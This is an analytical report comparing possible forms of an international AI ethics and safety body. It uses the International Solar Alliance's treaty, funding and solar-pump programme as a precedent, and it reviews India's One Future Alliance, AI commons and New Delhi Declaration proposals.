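# An international body for AI ethics and safety: proposals compared with the International Solar Alliance and the UN Global Digital Compact

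## What an international AI body could do, and the forms it could take

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation or lasting arrangement through which governments coordinate how they handle the technology. It might assess the evidence on risks, write common rules, or check that states and companies follow them. National governments currently make most of the binding rules, but there are also many international principles, summits and partnerships. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance as of October 2023, nearly a quarter of them inside the United Nations (UN) system, according to Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. Yet 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of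 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group.

The idea of one dedicated organisation gained prominence in spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would deal with "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the proposal, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts.

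States that want to coordinate on AI ethics and safety have roughly three choices. They can found a new organisation. They can form an alliance of willing countries on one issue, as India and France did for solar power when they launched the International Solar Alliance (ISA) in 2015. Or they can work through the UN, whose member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in September 2024.

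Founding a new body is probably the hardest of these options. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that states have recently tended to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations instead. The Advisory Body had a mandate to consider an agency and declined to recommend one. Its members concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They added that more serious and more concentrated risks could change that conclusion.

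States can also combine the three. The Carnegie Endowment's paper forecasts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that mix functions from different precedents. It therefore helps to identify the functions needed before choosing institutions to perform them.

### Ethics and safety

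AI ethics covers whether a system respects people's rights and treats them fairly, and who is accountable when it does not. AI safety covers accidents, misuse and loss of human control.

Racial profiling illustrates the ethics case. If a police force uses software that wrongly flags members of one ethnic group more often than others, most of the harm falls inside that country, and its courts and legislature have the power to stop it. Governments also disagree about what fairness demands. An international body can state common principles, compare national practice and help regulators who lack staff, but it has little reason to send inspectors. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 member states of UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) adopted in 2021, sets out principles and leaves governments to apply them.

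Suppose that a model helps someone develop a biological weapon. The model's developer may be in one country, the user in another and the victims anywhere in the world. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that because people can access AI across borders, national regulation may be unable to manage such risks even within a state's own territory. In this case, a government needs assurance about the conduct of a few developers abroad. That requires technical testers, some access to the models and a fast way to pass on warnings.

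There is also a political argument for a separate safety body, at least one that keeps to technical work. LawAI cites von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

Ethics and safety overlap, though. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from an Indian defence think tank, lists the first death caused by a self-driving car among the events behind the "ethics boom" of 2016–2018, when companies, academics and NGOs published dozens of statements of principle. A fatal crash is a safety failure, but deciding how much risk to tolerate, and on whose behalf, is an ethical choice even when engineers measure the risk. Separate bodies would need some way to handle these shared cases.

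### Five functions

The Advisory Body suggested asking which functions AI governance needs, rather than dwelling on which existing organisation it should copy. Published lists of functions vary in length, but most of their entries fit under five headings.

| Function | Matching functions in Ho and colleagues | Matching models in LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Scientific consensus-building |
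| Setting standards | Set norms and standards; support their implementation | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| Verifying compliance | Monitor compliance; control inputs such as computing power | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Responding to incidents | None | Stabilisation and emergency response |
| Sharing resources | Conduct or support safety research; develop frontier AI; distribute access | International joint research; distribution of benefits and access |

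Assessing evidence means gathering the research on a problem and setting out what experts agree on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for climate science, aiming to inform policy without prescribing it. A similar body for AI would have a harder time getting data, because researchers who study digital technologies often face limits on access, while climate researchers have rich data about well-understood mechanisms.

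Setting standards means agreeing on how developers should build, test or use a technology. In civil aviation, government and industry experts write safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and states enforce them by restricting access to their markets. An aircraft that leaves New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. Airlines and states have a commercial reason to comply, which a statement of principles cannot give them. Ho and colleagues doubt that an AI organisation could revise its standards as fast as the risks change.

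Verification means that someone other than the party concerned checks compliance. The IAEA combines inspections with monitoring under comprehensive safeguards agreements that 182 states have signed, and a serious breach can lead to action by the UN Security Council. Any such system needs rules precise enough to check and states that consent to inspection. An AI body would therefore have to agree on standards, including what counts as a dangerous model, before it could verify compliance with them.

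For incidents, the closest parallel is the World Health Organization (WHO), which can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" to alert all governments to an outbreak. An AI equivalent would need states to agree on what to report and how to grade it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear events as the precedent for an international system of AI risk categories. However, if a harmful system is already running in many countries, a warning may arrive after the damage, and the Advisory Body cautioned that a response which waits for a threat to appear may come too late. Incident response therefore seems better suited to supplementing the other functions than replacing them.

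The last function, sharing resources, covers money, computing power, data, training and access to models. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has pooled contributions since 2002. Ho and colleagues see two problems with applying this approach to advanced AI: the same system can be used for good or harm, so sharing it widely also spreads the danger, and many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to use what they receive. Sharing can also encourage cooperation. The IAEA was founded on a bargain that offered states the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees that they would not turn it into weapons. An AI body might likewise offer access to those who accept its rules.

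### Legal forms and what they bind a state to

A treaty creates the strongest obligation. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement is called. The convention also applies to the founding charters of international organisations. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

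Many treaties require states to ratify them after signing. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. Until it ratifies, a signatory need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision on it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose. If the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation must normally accept the reservation as well. Counts of signatories can therefore overstate how many states are bound by a treaty and how much of it applies to them.

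AI already has one treaty of this kind, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is legally binding on its parties, but its obligations are general and each party carries them out through its own legislation, which leaves governments a lot of room. *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on societies of AI agents, objects that the convention sets out values but lacks the means to put them into practice at the speed and scale at which such agents interact.

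A resolution of the UN General Assembly binds states far less. Each member has one vote, and the United Nations Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any question and make recommendations. Its first AI resolution, adopted by consensus in 2024 with over 120 co-sponsors, placed no legal duty on any government to change its conduct. The Assembly does, however, make binding decisions about the UN's own structure. It can create subsidiary organs, and it approves the budget and assigns the shares that members must pay. A member whose arrears reach two years' contributions can lose its vote. A resolution can therefore set up a working institution without placing duties on the states whose conduct the institution discusses. The Assembly did this in 2025, when it established a scientific panel and a recurring dialogue on AI.

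A political declaration is a text in which governments state shared principles or intentions. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as generally non-binding, though it may carry political or moral force. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works to codify international law, is now trying to clarify the wider category of non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition of such an agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" carefully, because a non-binding text may still guide the interpretation of a treaty and may have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

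The practical weakness is that a government can drop out without formally withdrawing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but did not endorse the ministerial statement at the next summit in Seoul six months later.

Informal networks involve even fewer written commitments. Ministries or agencies agree to exchange information and work together, often without their heads of government taking part. The international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, began this way in May 2024 with ten members. No treaty requires its members to share test results or act on them. The informal arrangement lets them start quickly and keep the work among specialists.

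A body's legal force does not reliably predict its effectiveness. The G7 group of large economies created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but its members review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The Advisory Body called it a useful template. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that enforcement remains difficult in times of geopolitical tension, even where bodies such as the IAEA can verify compliance. An AI body without a treaty would need some pressure comparable to FATF's, and one with a treaty would still need powerful states to back it when a member cheats.

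### Permanence, scope and five questions for every case

Whether a new AI body is permanent and whether its remit is narrow are separate questions, but debates often combine them into a choice between a standing body and an issue-based initiative. A standing body is an organisation with its own secretariat, budget and regular governing meetings that works between conferences. An issue-based initiative is cooperation by willing states on one subject, with or without such an organisation behind it.

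An international body can be both permanent and narrow, as the Solar Alliance is. The UN General Assembly is permanent and deals with nearly everything. The Bletchley summit lasted two days and covered only the safety of advanced AI. The Advisory Body was also temporary, but it covered the whole field, from human rights to computing power for poor countries.

A conference can adopt principles without becoming a permanent body, but inspection and incident response need standing staff who are available when something happens, and a fund needs someone to account for the money. The scope of the body mainly affects how much its members must agree on before they can begin. A narrow remit allows an early start, but leaves problems just outside it to other institutions or to none.

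The existing and proposed bodies can be compared by asking who belongs, who decides, who pays, what each body can require, and what it has done.

LawAI reports the worry that a very broad membership would move slowly and settle for the least that everyone can accept, and the opposite worry that a group without China would produce a fractured and ineffective regime. The voting rule and who supervises the staff between large meetings also matter. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman points to the IAEA, where a Board of Governors provides continuing oversight and the full membership meets once a year. Funding can come from compulsory contributions, voluntary gifts or industry. Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher on responsible AI, has proposed that AI companies fund a global body unconditionally, presumably because a body that depends on conditional gifts would find it hard to rule against its donors.

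An international body's power over its members depends partly on its legal form and partly on what they lose by ignoring it. Its results need to be assessed separately from adoption, which is easy to count but can be mistaken for results. Almost all countries formally support UNESCO's Recommendation, but MP-IDSA judges that governments have done little to implement it, partly because they are not rewarded for doing so or penalised for neglecting it.

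## The International Solar Alliance: how it was built and what it has achieved

The International Solar Alliance has done well if judged only by adoption. It went from a declaration to a treaty in force in about two years. By November 2026 it had 130 signatories and members (Rodríguez Delis, 2026, *India presidenta por tercer mandato de Alianza Solar Internacional*). Its results are harder to establish. India pays nearly all of its running costs, and it has contributed little to the worldwide boom in solar power.

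### From the Paris launch to a treaty in force

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and French President François Hollande launched the alliance on 30 November 2015, during the UN climate conference in Paris. They aimed it at 121 countries that lie wholly or partly between the Tropic of Cancer and the Tropic of Capricorn. The idea was that sunny countries could lower the cost of equipment and loans by pooling their demand. A steering committee made decisions until a treaty, the framework agreement, could replace it. The agreement opened for signature on 15 November 2016 at the climate conference in Marrakech, where more than 20 countries signed, as Down To Earth reported.

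The agreement would take effect 30 days after any 15 countries had ratified it. The United Nations' *Framework Agreement on the establishment of the International Solar Alliance (ISA)* (2018), the registered entry for the treaty, lists France first, on 24 April 2017, and India fourth, on 28 June. Guinea was the fifteenth to ratify, on 6 November, so the treaty took effect on 6 December 2017. The other 12 were all developing countries, including Nauru and Tuvalu, which together have about 20,000 people. Requiring ratification by rich donors or large solar manufacturers would probably have delayed the treaty, but it would also have tested whether those countries meant to take part.

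The first Assembly met near Delhi in October 2018 and voted to open membership to every UN member state. The Parliament of Bhutan's copy of the *Framework Agreement* contains the amended wording. Before the amendment, a country outside the tropics could only become a "partner country", which could join a programme if the members already in it agreed. The amendment needed a two-thirds vote and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of the members, each through its own constitutional procedure. It came into force 27 months after the vote, on 8 January 2021, by which time it had 30 acceptances, according to the United Nations' 2021 entry for the amended *Framework Agreement*. An earlier Indian statement, published by the Embassy of India in Sweden, gave the date as 15 July 2020, but NDTV reported that India's foreign ministry later gave the January date too.

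Sweden signed in April 2021 and became a party that July. The United States joined the same year. Counts from the Indian embassy's statement, a status list by the International Solar Alliance (2019) and the Alliance's *Assembly* page show that ratifications lagged behind signatures.

| Date | Countries that had signed | Countries that had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 79 | 57 |
| July 2020 | 87 | 67 |
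| Sixth Assembly, 2023 | 116 | 94 |
| Seventh Assembly, November 2024 | 120 | 103 |

Of the 57 countries that had ratified by September 2019, 40 were least developed countries or small island states. The ISA exists to help these countries, but few of them can afford to fund it.

### What members agree to, and who decides

Utrikesdepartementet's *Ramavtal om inrättande av Internationella solenergialliansen (ISA)* (2021), the Swedish foreign ministry's edition of the treaty, has 14 short articles and places few duties on members. Each member appoints a National Focal Point, a permanent contact who works with counterparts in other countries to identify common interests and draft proposals. Members also share information about their needs, domestic measures and obstacles, but only for the uses of solar power where they want collective help. The agreement does not oblige them to install solar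 capacity, pay money or accept inspections. The ISA can manage without inspectors because a solar pump in Benin works whether or not Fiji keeps its promises, whereas many AI safety commitments depend on other countries keeping theirs.

The alliance does its practical work through programmes, and members choose which ones to join. Suppose that Mali and Niger want to buy solar pumps together. Their Focal Points draft a proposal, and the secretariat circulates it to all members. If at least two members support it and no more than two countries object, the programme opens. Countries that want to take part sign a joint declaration, and from then on they alone decide how to run the programme and find the money for it.

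This arrangement lets a few countries start a programme without waiting for the rest. Its weakness is that only three objections can stop a programme in an organisation with more than 100 members. The rule works as long as no member has a strong reason to obstruct, which is a fair assumption for solar pumps.

The Assembly is the alliance's highest authority. Ministers meet once a year, and each member has one vote. Procedural decisions need a simple majority, and substantive ones need two-thirds of those present and voting. The Assembly approves the operating budget and selects the Director General, who hires the staff, must raise money, and serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. A Standing Committee guides the Assembly's work. It consists of the president, the co-president and eight vice-presidents, two from each of four regions. Seniority in ratifying the treaty determines who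 gets the vice-presidencies, according to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office.

A Singapore working paper that ThePrint quotes in *International Solar Alliance is slowing down. Who's really paying the bill?* (2026) argues that the ISA agreement lacks the characteristics of a treaty because it places no binding obligations on members. This overstates the legal point, since an agreement can be a treaty however little it demands, and this one does contain a few duties. But it is about right as a description of how little leverage the ISA has over its members. The treaty established a lasting organisation with votes, a budget procedure and a secretariat, which India must treat as a legal person under a separate host agreement. The light obligations probably explain why so many governments ratified it.

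### Who pays

Members pay no compulsory dues. Governments, UN agencies and companies can give voluntarily, but the Assembly must approve any company's gift that might create a conflict of interest. The treaty records India's initial pledge of $27 million over five years for buildings, running costs and a corpus fund, an endowment whose returns support the budget. Two Indian state companies added $1 million each. In October 2022 the Assembly approved a system of annual voluntary contributions.

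Members other than India have contributed little money to the ISA. ThePrint, drawing on the ISA's annual reports and financial statements, found that members had paid $46.97 million in voluntary contributions by 2025, of which $46.64 million came from India and about $330,000 from all other members combined. In 2025, the ISA's core income from members consisted of $11 million from India and $200,000 from ten other countries combined. India and its state companies also supplied $32 million of the $36 million in the corpus fund. France, the ISA's other co-founder, announced a voluntary contribution of €50,000 for 2026, according to webindia123's *France secures re-election as ISA co-president* (2026).

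Money for programmes comes from a wider range of donors. By September 2025 international organisations had provided $17.64 million, and members other than India had provided $3.9 million of the $5.6 million they had committed. Since 2021 France has given €1.25 million to the ISA's training centres. Altogether the ISA has raised a little over $20 million for its programmes in a decade.

The ISA's best-known target is for governments, banks and companies to invest a total of $1 trillion in solar power by 2030. The ISA would neither hold nor control this money. Director General Ashish Khanna describes the ISA as a "catalysing institution", one that uses small public sums to draw in private investment.

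Its main tool for this is the Global Solar Facility, a fund that offers payment guarantees and insurance. For example, a company may want to build a $10 million solar grid for villages, but banks fear that customers won't pay their bills. A guarantee fund promises to cover the first $1 million of losses. If that persuades the banks to lend, $1 million of public money has helped finance a $10 million project, and if the customers do pay, the fund can use the same $1 million again. The ISA plans to use $50 million in this way to attract $700 million, with $200 million going to an Africa Solar Facility and $500 million to a renewable energy fund in Nigeria.

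Most of that remains a plan. By July 2026 the African facility had raised $74 million and had not begun operating. India and the World Bank had committed $25 million each. Brazil, Germany and Australia had praised the facility at the Assembly in October 2025 but had not contributed. Outlook Business' *ISA Launches Solar Investment Platforms and $400 Million Africa Solar Facility* gave a figure of $400 million, twice the later target. In November 2026 India's renewable energy minister, Pralhad Joshi, still described the facility as a $200 million fund. Figures in ISA announcements can therefore refer to targets, pledges or cash.

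Ajay Mathur, a former Director General of the ISA, says that investors exaggerate the risk of lending in Africa, where he says borrowers repay 98 per cent of loans. If so, guarantees would seldom pay out, and a small fund could back many loans. But a guarantee helps only if a buyer has a way to pay, and the ISA's first programme had trouble meeting that condition.

### One programme from start to finish: solar water pumps

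The ISA announced its programme for solar power in farming in April 2016, before the treaty had opened for signature. Solar pumps let farmers irrigate without diesel or a grid connection, but they are expensive to buy, and a country ordering a few hundred has little bargaining power. The secretariat therefore called for expressions of interest, asking members how many pumps they wanted, and 22 countries replied (Koshy, 2023).

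The countries together asked for 272,579 pumps. The International Solar Alliance's *Bid Report for International Competitive Bidding (ICB)* lists 80,000 for Congo, 50,000 each for Benin and Sudan, and 30,000 for Uganda, with smaller requests down to six for Zambia. Tuvalu asked for 10,000, roughly one per inhabitant. Requests like Tuvalu's suggest that some governments asked for what they would like to have rather than what they planned to buy, and none of them had to buy anything.

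Energy Efficiency Services Limited, an Indian state-backed company, ran the tender for the ISA. It invited bids on 16 May 2019 and opened the price bids on 27 September. Five firms competed, all Indian companies or Indian subsidiaries. The bids for one common type, a five-horsepower direct-current submersible pump, show how much the outcome varied. The prices cover delivery and installation but not long-term maintenance.

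| Bidder | Countries it bid for | Price in Benin | Price in Fiji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refex | 15 | $4,227 | no bid |
| Premier | 12 | $7,823 | no bid |
| Rotomag | 12 | $7,840 | no bid |
| Shakti | 22 | $11,764 | $12,205 |
| Grundfos | 12 | $17,753 | no bid |

In *Scaling Solar Application for Agricultural Use*, the International Solar Alliance puts the tender's prices at about 47 per cent below those prevailing in Africa. It does not explain which bids or earlier prices it compared, and bidders' prices varied fourfold, so the choice makes a big difference. The lowest offers for large buyers do look low compared with the rest, but small buyers did much worse. Seven of the 22 countries attracted only one bidder. One of them was Fiji, which requested 27 pumps and was offered a price nearly three times the lowest one in Benin. Firms could choose which countries to serve, so combining the countries'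 requests in one tender did not get them all equally good offers.

At the lowest Benin price, all the pumps in the pool would have cost about $1.15 billion. Ministries were enthusiastic when ISA staff and consultants visited member countries, but the countries had large deficits and debts, farmers earned too little to buy pumps themselves, and development banks had no dedicated programme for them. A fund run by India, Brazil and South Africa through the UN provided $2 million for a pilot in ten countries, enough to buy fewer than 500 pumps at the same price.

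The ISA's list of achievements for the programme includes 25 feasibility reports, a handbook, the pilot and an agreement with another organisation on a trust fund for one million pumps, but not the number of pumps installed from the pooled demand. A later tender, published by the Embassy of India in Sweden, was for pumps in Burundi, Ethiopia, Suriname, Mozambique and Cuba, which the ISA would pay for through grants. None of those countries was in the original pool. The programme had moved from bulk buying paid for by members to small demonstrations paid for by donors.

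The tender did show what a large order might cost, but to get pumps delivered, the ISA would have needed binding orders and a lender ready before the bidding began. It has since returned to joint procurement. In October 2025 Khanna announced that 16 countries would procure solar projects together, and Down To Earth's *ISA plans to replicate India's PM-KUSUM to power farms and rural homes* describes joint electronic procurement for small island states. Grouping the islands might at least address the single-bidder problem, if suppliers have to bid for the whole group.

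### Results against the targets

At its launch the ISA promised $1 trillion of investment by 2030, 1,000 gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity and energy access for one billion people. The capacity target now looks modest compared with total world solar capacity, which reached about 2,800 GW in 2025. Countries added 610 GW in that year alone. *Solar energy is central to COP31's electrification goal* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the ISA now aims to enable 6,000 GW. Khanna puts worldwide solar investment at $1.6 trillion a year. That seems high, but even at half that rate, the world would pass the ISA's investment target in well under two years.

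None of this shows what the ISA contributed. China, which has never joined, installed about 370 GW of the 610 GW added in 2025 and makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. At the 2025 Assembly, the French representative called a fall of over 80 per cent in the cost of solar power in ten years a collective success of the ISA. A McKinsey report cited by ThePrint attributes the decline to an industrialised supply chain led by Chinese manufacturers, and traces it back to the 1990s, long before the alliance existed. The ISA raised about $20 million for programmes over ten years, and its largest attempt at bulk buying led to no reported bulk purchase, so it cannot have moved the world price of panels by much.

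It is fairer to judge the ISA by what it did itself. Its largest programme pays for demonstration projects, such as solar power for health centres in Uganda and Burkina Faso, and had completed 22 of 27 approved projects by September 2025. Progress has been slow on training centres for engineers, technicians and officials. The goal is 50 by 2030, but in July 2026 only 11 were operating and six were in development. Joshi's count of 17 centres in November 2026 equals the July figures for both groups combined. A 2021 scheme to subsidise projects in the least developed countries closed in 2025 without receiving any funds. A plan to connect power grids across borders will take decades, as Khanna himself acknowledges.

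These projects may well have helped the places that received them. A working solar-powered clinic is a benefit, and a trained official can shape policy for years in ways that no project list records. The treaty requires the Assembly to assess the programmes' combined effect on the deployment, cost and financing of solar power. Because solar capacity is rising almost everywhere, a proper assessment would compare countries that received support with similar countries that did not. Counts of centres and projects cannot show how much of the growth is due to the Alliance.

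### Criticisms and replies

Priyanka Chaturvedi, a member of India's upper house, asked the government in December 2024 whether the ISA was underfunded and understaffed. In its written answer, published in the Rajya Sabha's *International Solar Alliance* (2024), the government listed 35 permanent staff, 18 on contract or secondment, and plans to hire 20 more. It put India's support at more than 4.75 billion rupees, about $56 million at the time, but did not address whether that was enough. In defence, Khanna argues that wars and shrinking aid budgets have made grants much harder to find, and that income from the guarantee business could one day replace them, though that business has not yet started.

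The ISA depends on India partly by design. India hosts its headquarters and has always held its presidency, and the minister who presides over the ISA also heads the ministry that funds it. CSEP, an Indian think tank, describes the alliance as a deliberate instrument of Indian economic statecraft. It is not improper for a founder to have its own motives, and the secretariat would not exist without India's money. But equal votes mean less when one member could close the organisation by stopping its payments. Mathur has suggested moving the ISA's budget from India's renewable energy ministry to its foreign ministry to underline the alliance's international character, but this would do little to reduce the dependence. Mathur's other suggestion, to learn from bodies that no longer rely on their founding countries, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, addresses the problem more directly.

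Khanna answers the complaint about slow projects by arguing that the ISA has to attempt many things because only some will succeed. It recently added help with digitisation and AI for power systems. The ISA has a few dozen staff and ten programmes, so I think attempting fewer things would work better. The pump tender is a good example of an idea that needed more money and persistence rather than more projects alongside it.

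China's absence is the most awkward gap in the ISA's membership. Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Global Trade Research Initiative, a think tank, asks how a solar alliance can ignore the country that its members buy their panels from. The ISA can fulfil its mandate to spread solar power using Chinese panels without China as a member, but it was also set up to lower equipment costs, and it has little influence over those while the main manufacturer remains outside.

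### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), that covered 66 bodies. News On AIR's *US withdraws from over 60 global organizations, including several UN bodies* (2026) lists the ISA among them. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the order requires federal agencies to stop participating in and funding these organisations on the ground that they work against American interests. Under the ISA's treaty, a member leaves by giving three months' notice to India, which keeps the official text. The member faces no penalty and does not have to give a reason.

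The direct financial loss from the US exit was small. The United States had signed grant agreements worth nearly $1.6 million and had paid about $981,000 by June 2025, leaving at most about $600,000 unpaid. CarbonCopy's *US pulling out of ISA throws spanner in works for ties* relays a warning that the exit could make the $1 trillion target harder to reach, and quotes former US climate envoy John Kerry, who called it a "gift to China". US membership may have reassured some private investors, but that effect is hard to measure, and the target was already far beyond what the ISA's own funds could achieve.

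Few, if any, other countries followed the United States out of the ISA. It had about 125 members and signatories in October 2025 and 130 a year later. India won a third term as president at the Assembly in November 2026, and France kept the co-presidency only after a contested vote against Burkina Faso.

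## India's proposals to carry the alliance model to AI

No government appears to have formally proposed an AI counterpart to the Solar Alliance. The comparison comes mostly from policy commentary. India's government has made two related proposals: a technology alliance that seems never to have opened, and a set of shared AI resources, launched at a summit in February 2026 without an organisation to run them.

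### Who has suggested an AI alliance

Santanu Mishra, an Indian management consultant, makes the most direct link to the ISA in *Responsible AI & Global Governance* (2025). Mishra describes India's proposed One Future Alliance as the Modi government's third major global initiative, after the ISA and a coalition on disaster-resilient infrastructure. Mishra also suggests a "Global South AI Alliance" of developing countries to shape rules and funding, but does not say how its members would vote or who would pay for it.

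Other proposals addressed to India use different models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* urged the summit to form coalitions around shared needs, such as cloud computing or training, rather than around geopolitical blocs. This is close to the ISA's practice of letting members choose their programmes. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suggested a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory funded by many states. According to Singh's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*, middle powers would use it to pool money and data.

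Only one of these ideas would restrain developers. In Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, Sundeep Waslekar proposes that India rally developing countries behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement", which would start with a global cap on computing power.

Modi has asked for an agreement on AI rather than a new body. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20* reports that at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 he called for an international pact covering safety-by-design and clear lines of accountability. The summit India hosted three months later did not produce such a pact.

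### The One Future Alliance

India proposed the One Future Alliance during its 2023 G20 presidency. The plan grew out of India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that government and companies can build on. Aadhaar, for example, gives residents a digital identity, and UPI lets them send money between banks. G20 leaders took note of the alliance in their declaration that September, describing it as a voluntary initiative to provide training, technical help and funding for such systems in low- and middle-income countries.

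Mishra gives the alliance a wider purpose, including technical support for responsible AI governance. The alliance would be based in India and open to other organisations as well as governments. India also announced two companion projects. One is an online repository that describes 54 digital systems from 16 countries in a standard format, so that other governments can copy them. The other is a Social Impact Fund to help developing countries put such systems in place. India pledged $25 million for the fund, nearly as much as its initial $27 million pledge to the ISA.

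The alliance itself seems to have stalled. Mishra still called it "proposed" in October 2025, two years after the G20 summit, and there is no sign of a founding treaty, a secretariat or a list of members. The ISA had a treaty in force about two years after its launch. The reasons for the difference are unclear. Perhaps the alliance had little to do because the repository and the fund could go ahead without it.

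### The pitch for a global AI commons

Before the February 2026 summit, Indian officials talked less about an alliance and more about a "commons", a stock of AI resources that countries could use without each having to build their own. Abhishek Singh heads the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for AI computing, data and skills. His outline, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*, had three parts:

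- an open-source repository of AI tools for farming, health care and education, which any country could use
- a "Trust Commons" covering safeguards against bias, regulation of deepfakes and watermarks for AI-generated content
- a common funding facility to pay for both.

A summit working group took up shared computing power, which the outline did not include. India, Egypt and Kenya chaired the group, which pushed for governments to treat AI infrastructure as a global public good, affordable and shared across borders, according to NDTV's *Democratising Artificial Intelligence*. The group's language resembles that of a December white paper in which the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) argued for treating computing power, datasets and models as shared resources within India.

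India's domestic programmes give some idea of the terms. The IndiaAI Mission offers access to about 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at roughly $1.15 an hour, less than half the global average that Mishra cites. A national platform called AIKosh held 5,722 datasets and 251 models by December 2025. Access is "permission-based", so contributors keep control over how others use their data, according to w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI*. Bhashini, a government translation project, has more than 350 Indian-language models, which India has offered to share with other developing countries.

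These terms would have very different effects abroad. Language models are easy to copy and send. Permission-based data is less freely shared because its owner can refuse a request, though that is sensible for something like medical records. Computing power is the hardest to share, since an hour of chip time given to a researcher in Nairobi is an hour that an Indian start-up cannot use. Abhishek Singh's outline did not offer foreign users India's subsidised price.

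Tuberculosis screening shows why the funding mattered. Mishra reports that AI-based diagnosis now covers 72 per cent of India's districts and has cut detection time from 14 days to 45 minutes. If Kenya wanted to adopt the same software, a repository could supply the code, but Kenya would still have to test it on Kenyan patients, train health workers and pay for computing. In the ISA's pump programme, governments similarly asked for equipment they could not afford.

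### What the New Delhi Declaration adopted

Governments agreed the New Delhi Declaration at the summit, and India published it on 21 February 2026. It had 88 endorsers at first, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), and 91 by the time New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, covered it in March. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts describe all 92 as countries. The endorsers include China, Russia, the United States and the rest of the G7.

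Two of the three parts of Abhishek Singh's outline survived in some form. The repository became the Global AI Impact Commons, and the Trust Commons became the Trusted AI Commons. The third part, a common funding facility, does not appear in the declaration. The endorsers recognised that affordable access to computing power was important, but none of them promised to provide it.

| Product | What it is for | Wording in the declaration |
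|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | "Take note"; voluntary and non-binding |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying and scaling up successful uses of AI | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared technical tools, benchmarks and good practice | "Recognize the development of"; voluntary and non-binding |
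| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Linking researchers and pooling research capabilities | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Platform on AI for social empowerment | Exchanging knowledge and methods | "Take note of the development of"; voluntary |
| Principles on reskilling | Helping workers adapt to AI | "Take note"; voluntary |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | Reducing AI's demand for energy and other resources | "Recognize"; voluntary |

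In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note" of a document acknowledges that it exists without approving it, so *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) overstates the charter's status when it describes it as adopted in the final declaration. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. That figure is a better measure of support for India's access agenda than the 92 names on the declaration.

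The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It never uses the word "safety", and its section on risk refers instead to "secure and trusted AI". Singh and colleagues note that the working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of methods for testing and evaluating AI in developing countries. The Trusted AI Commons covers much of the same ground, so the change may be mainly in wording.

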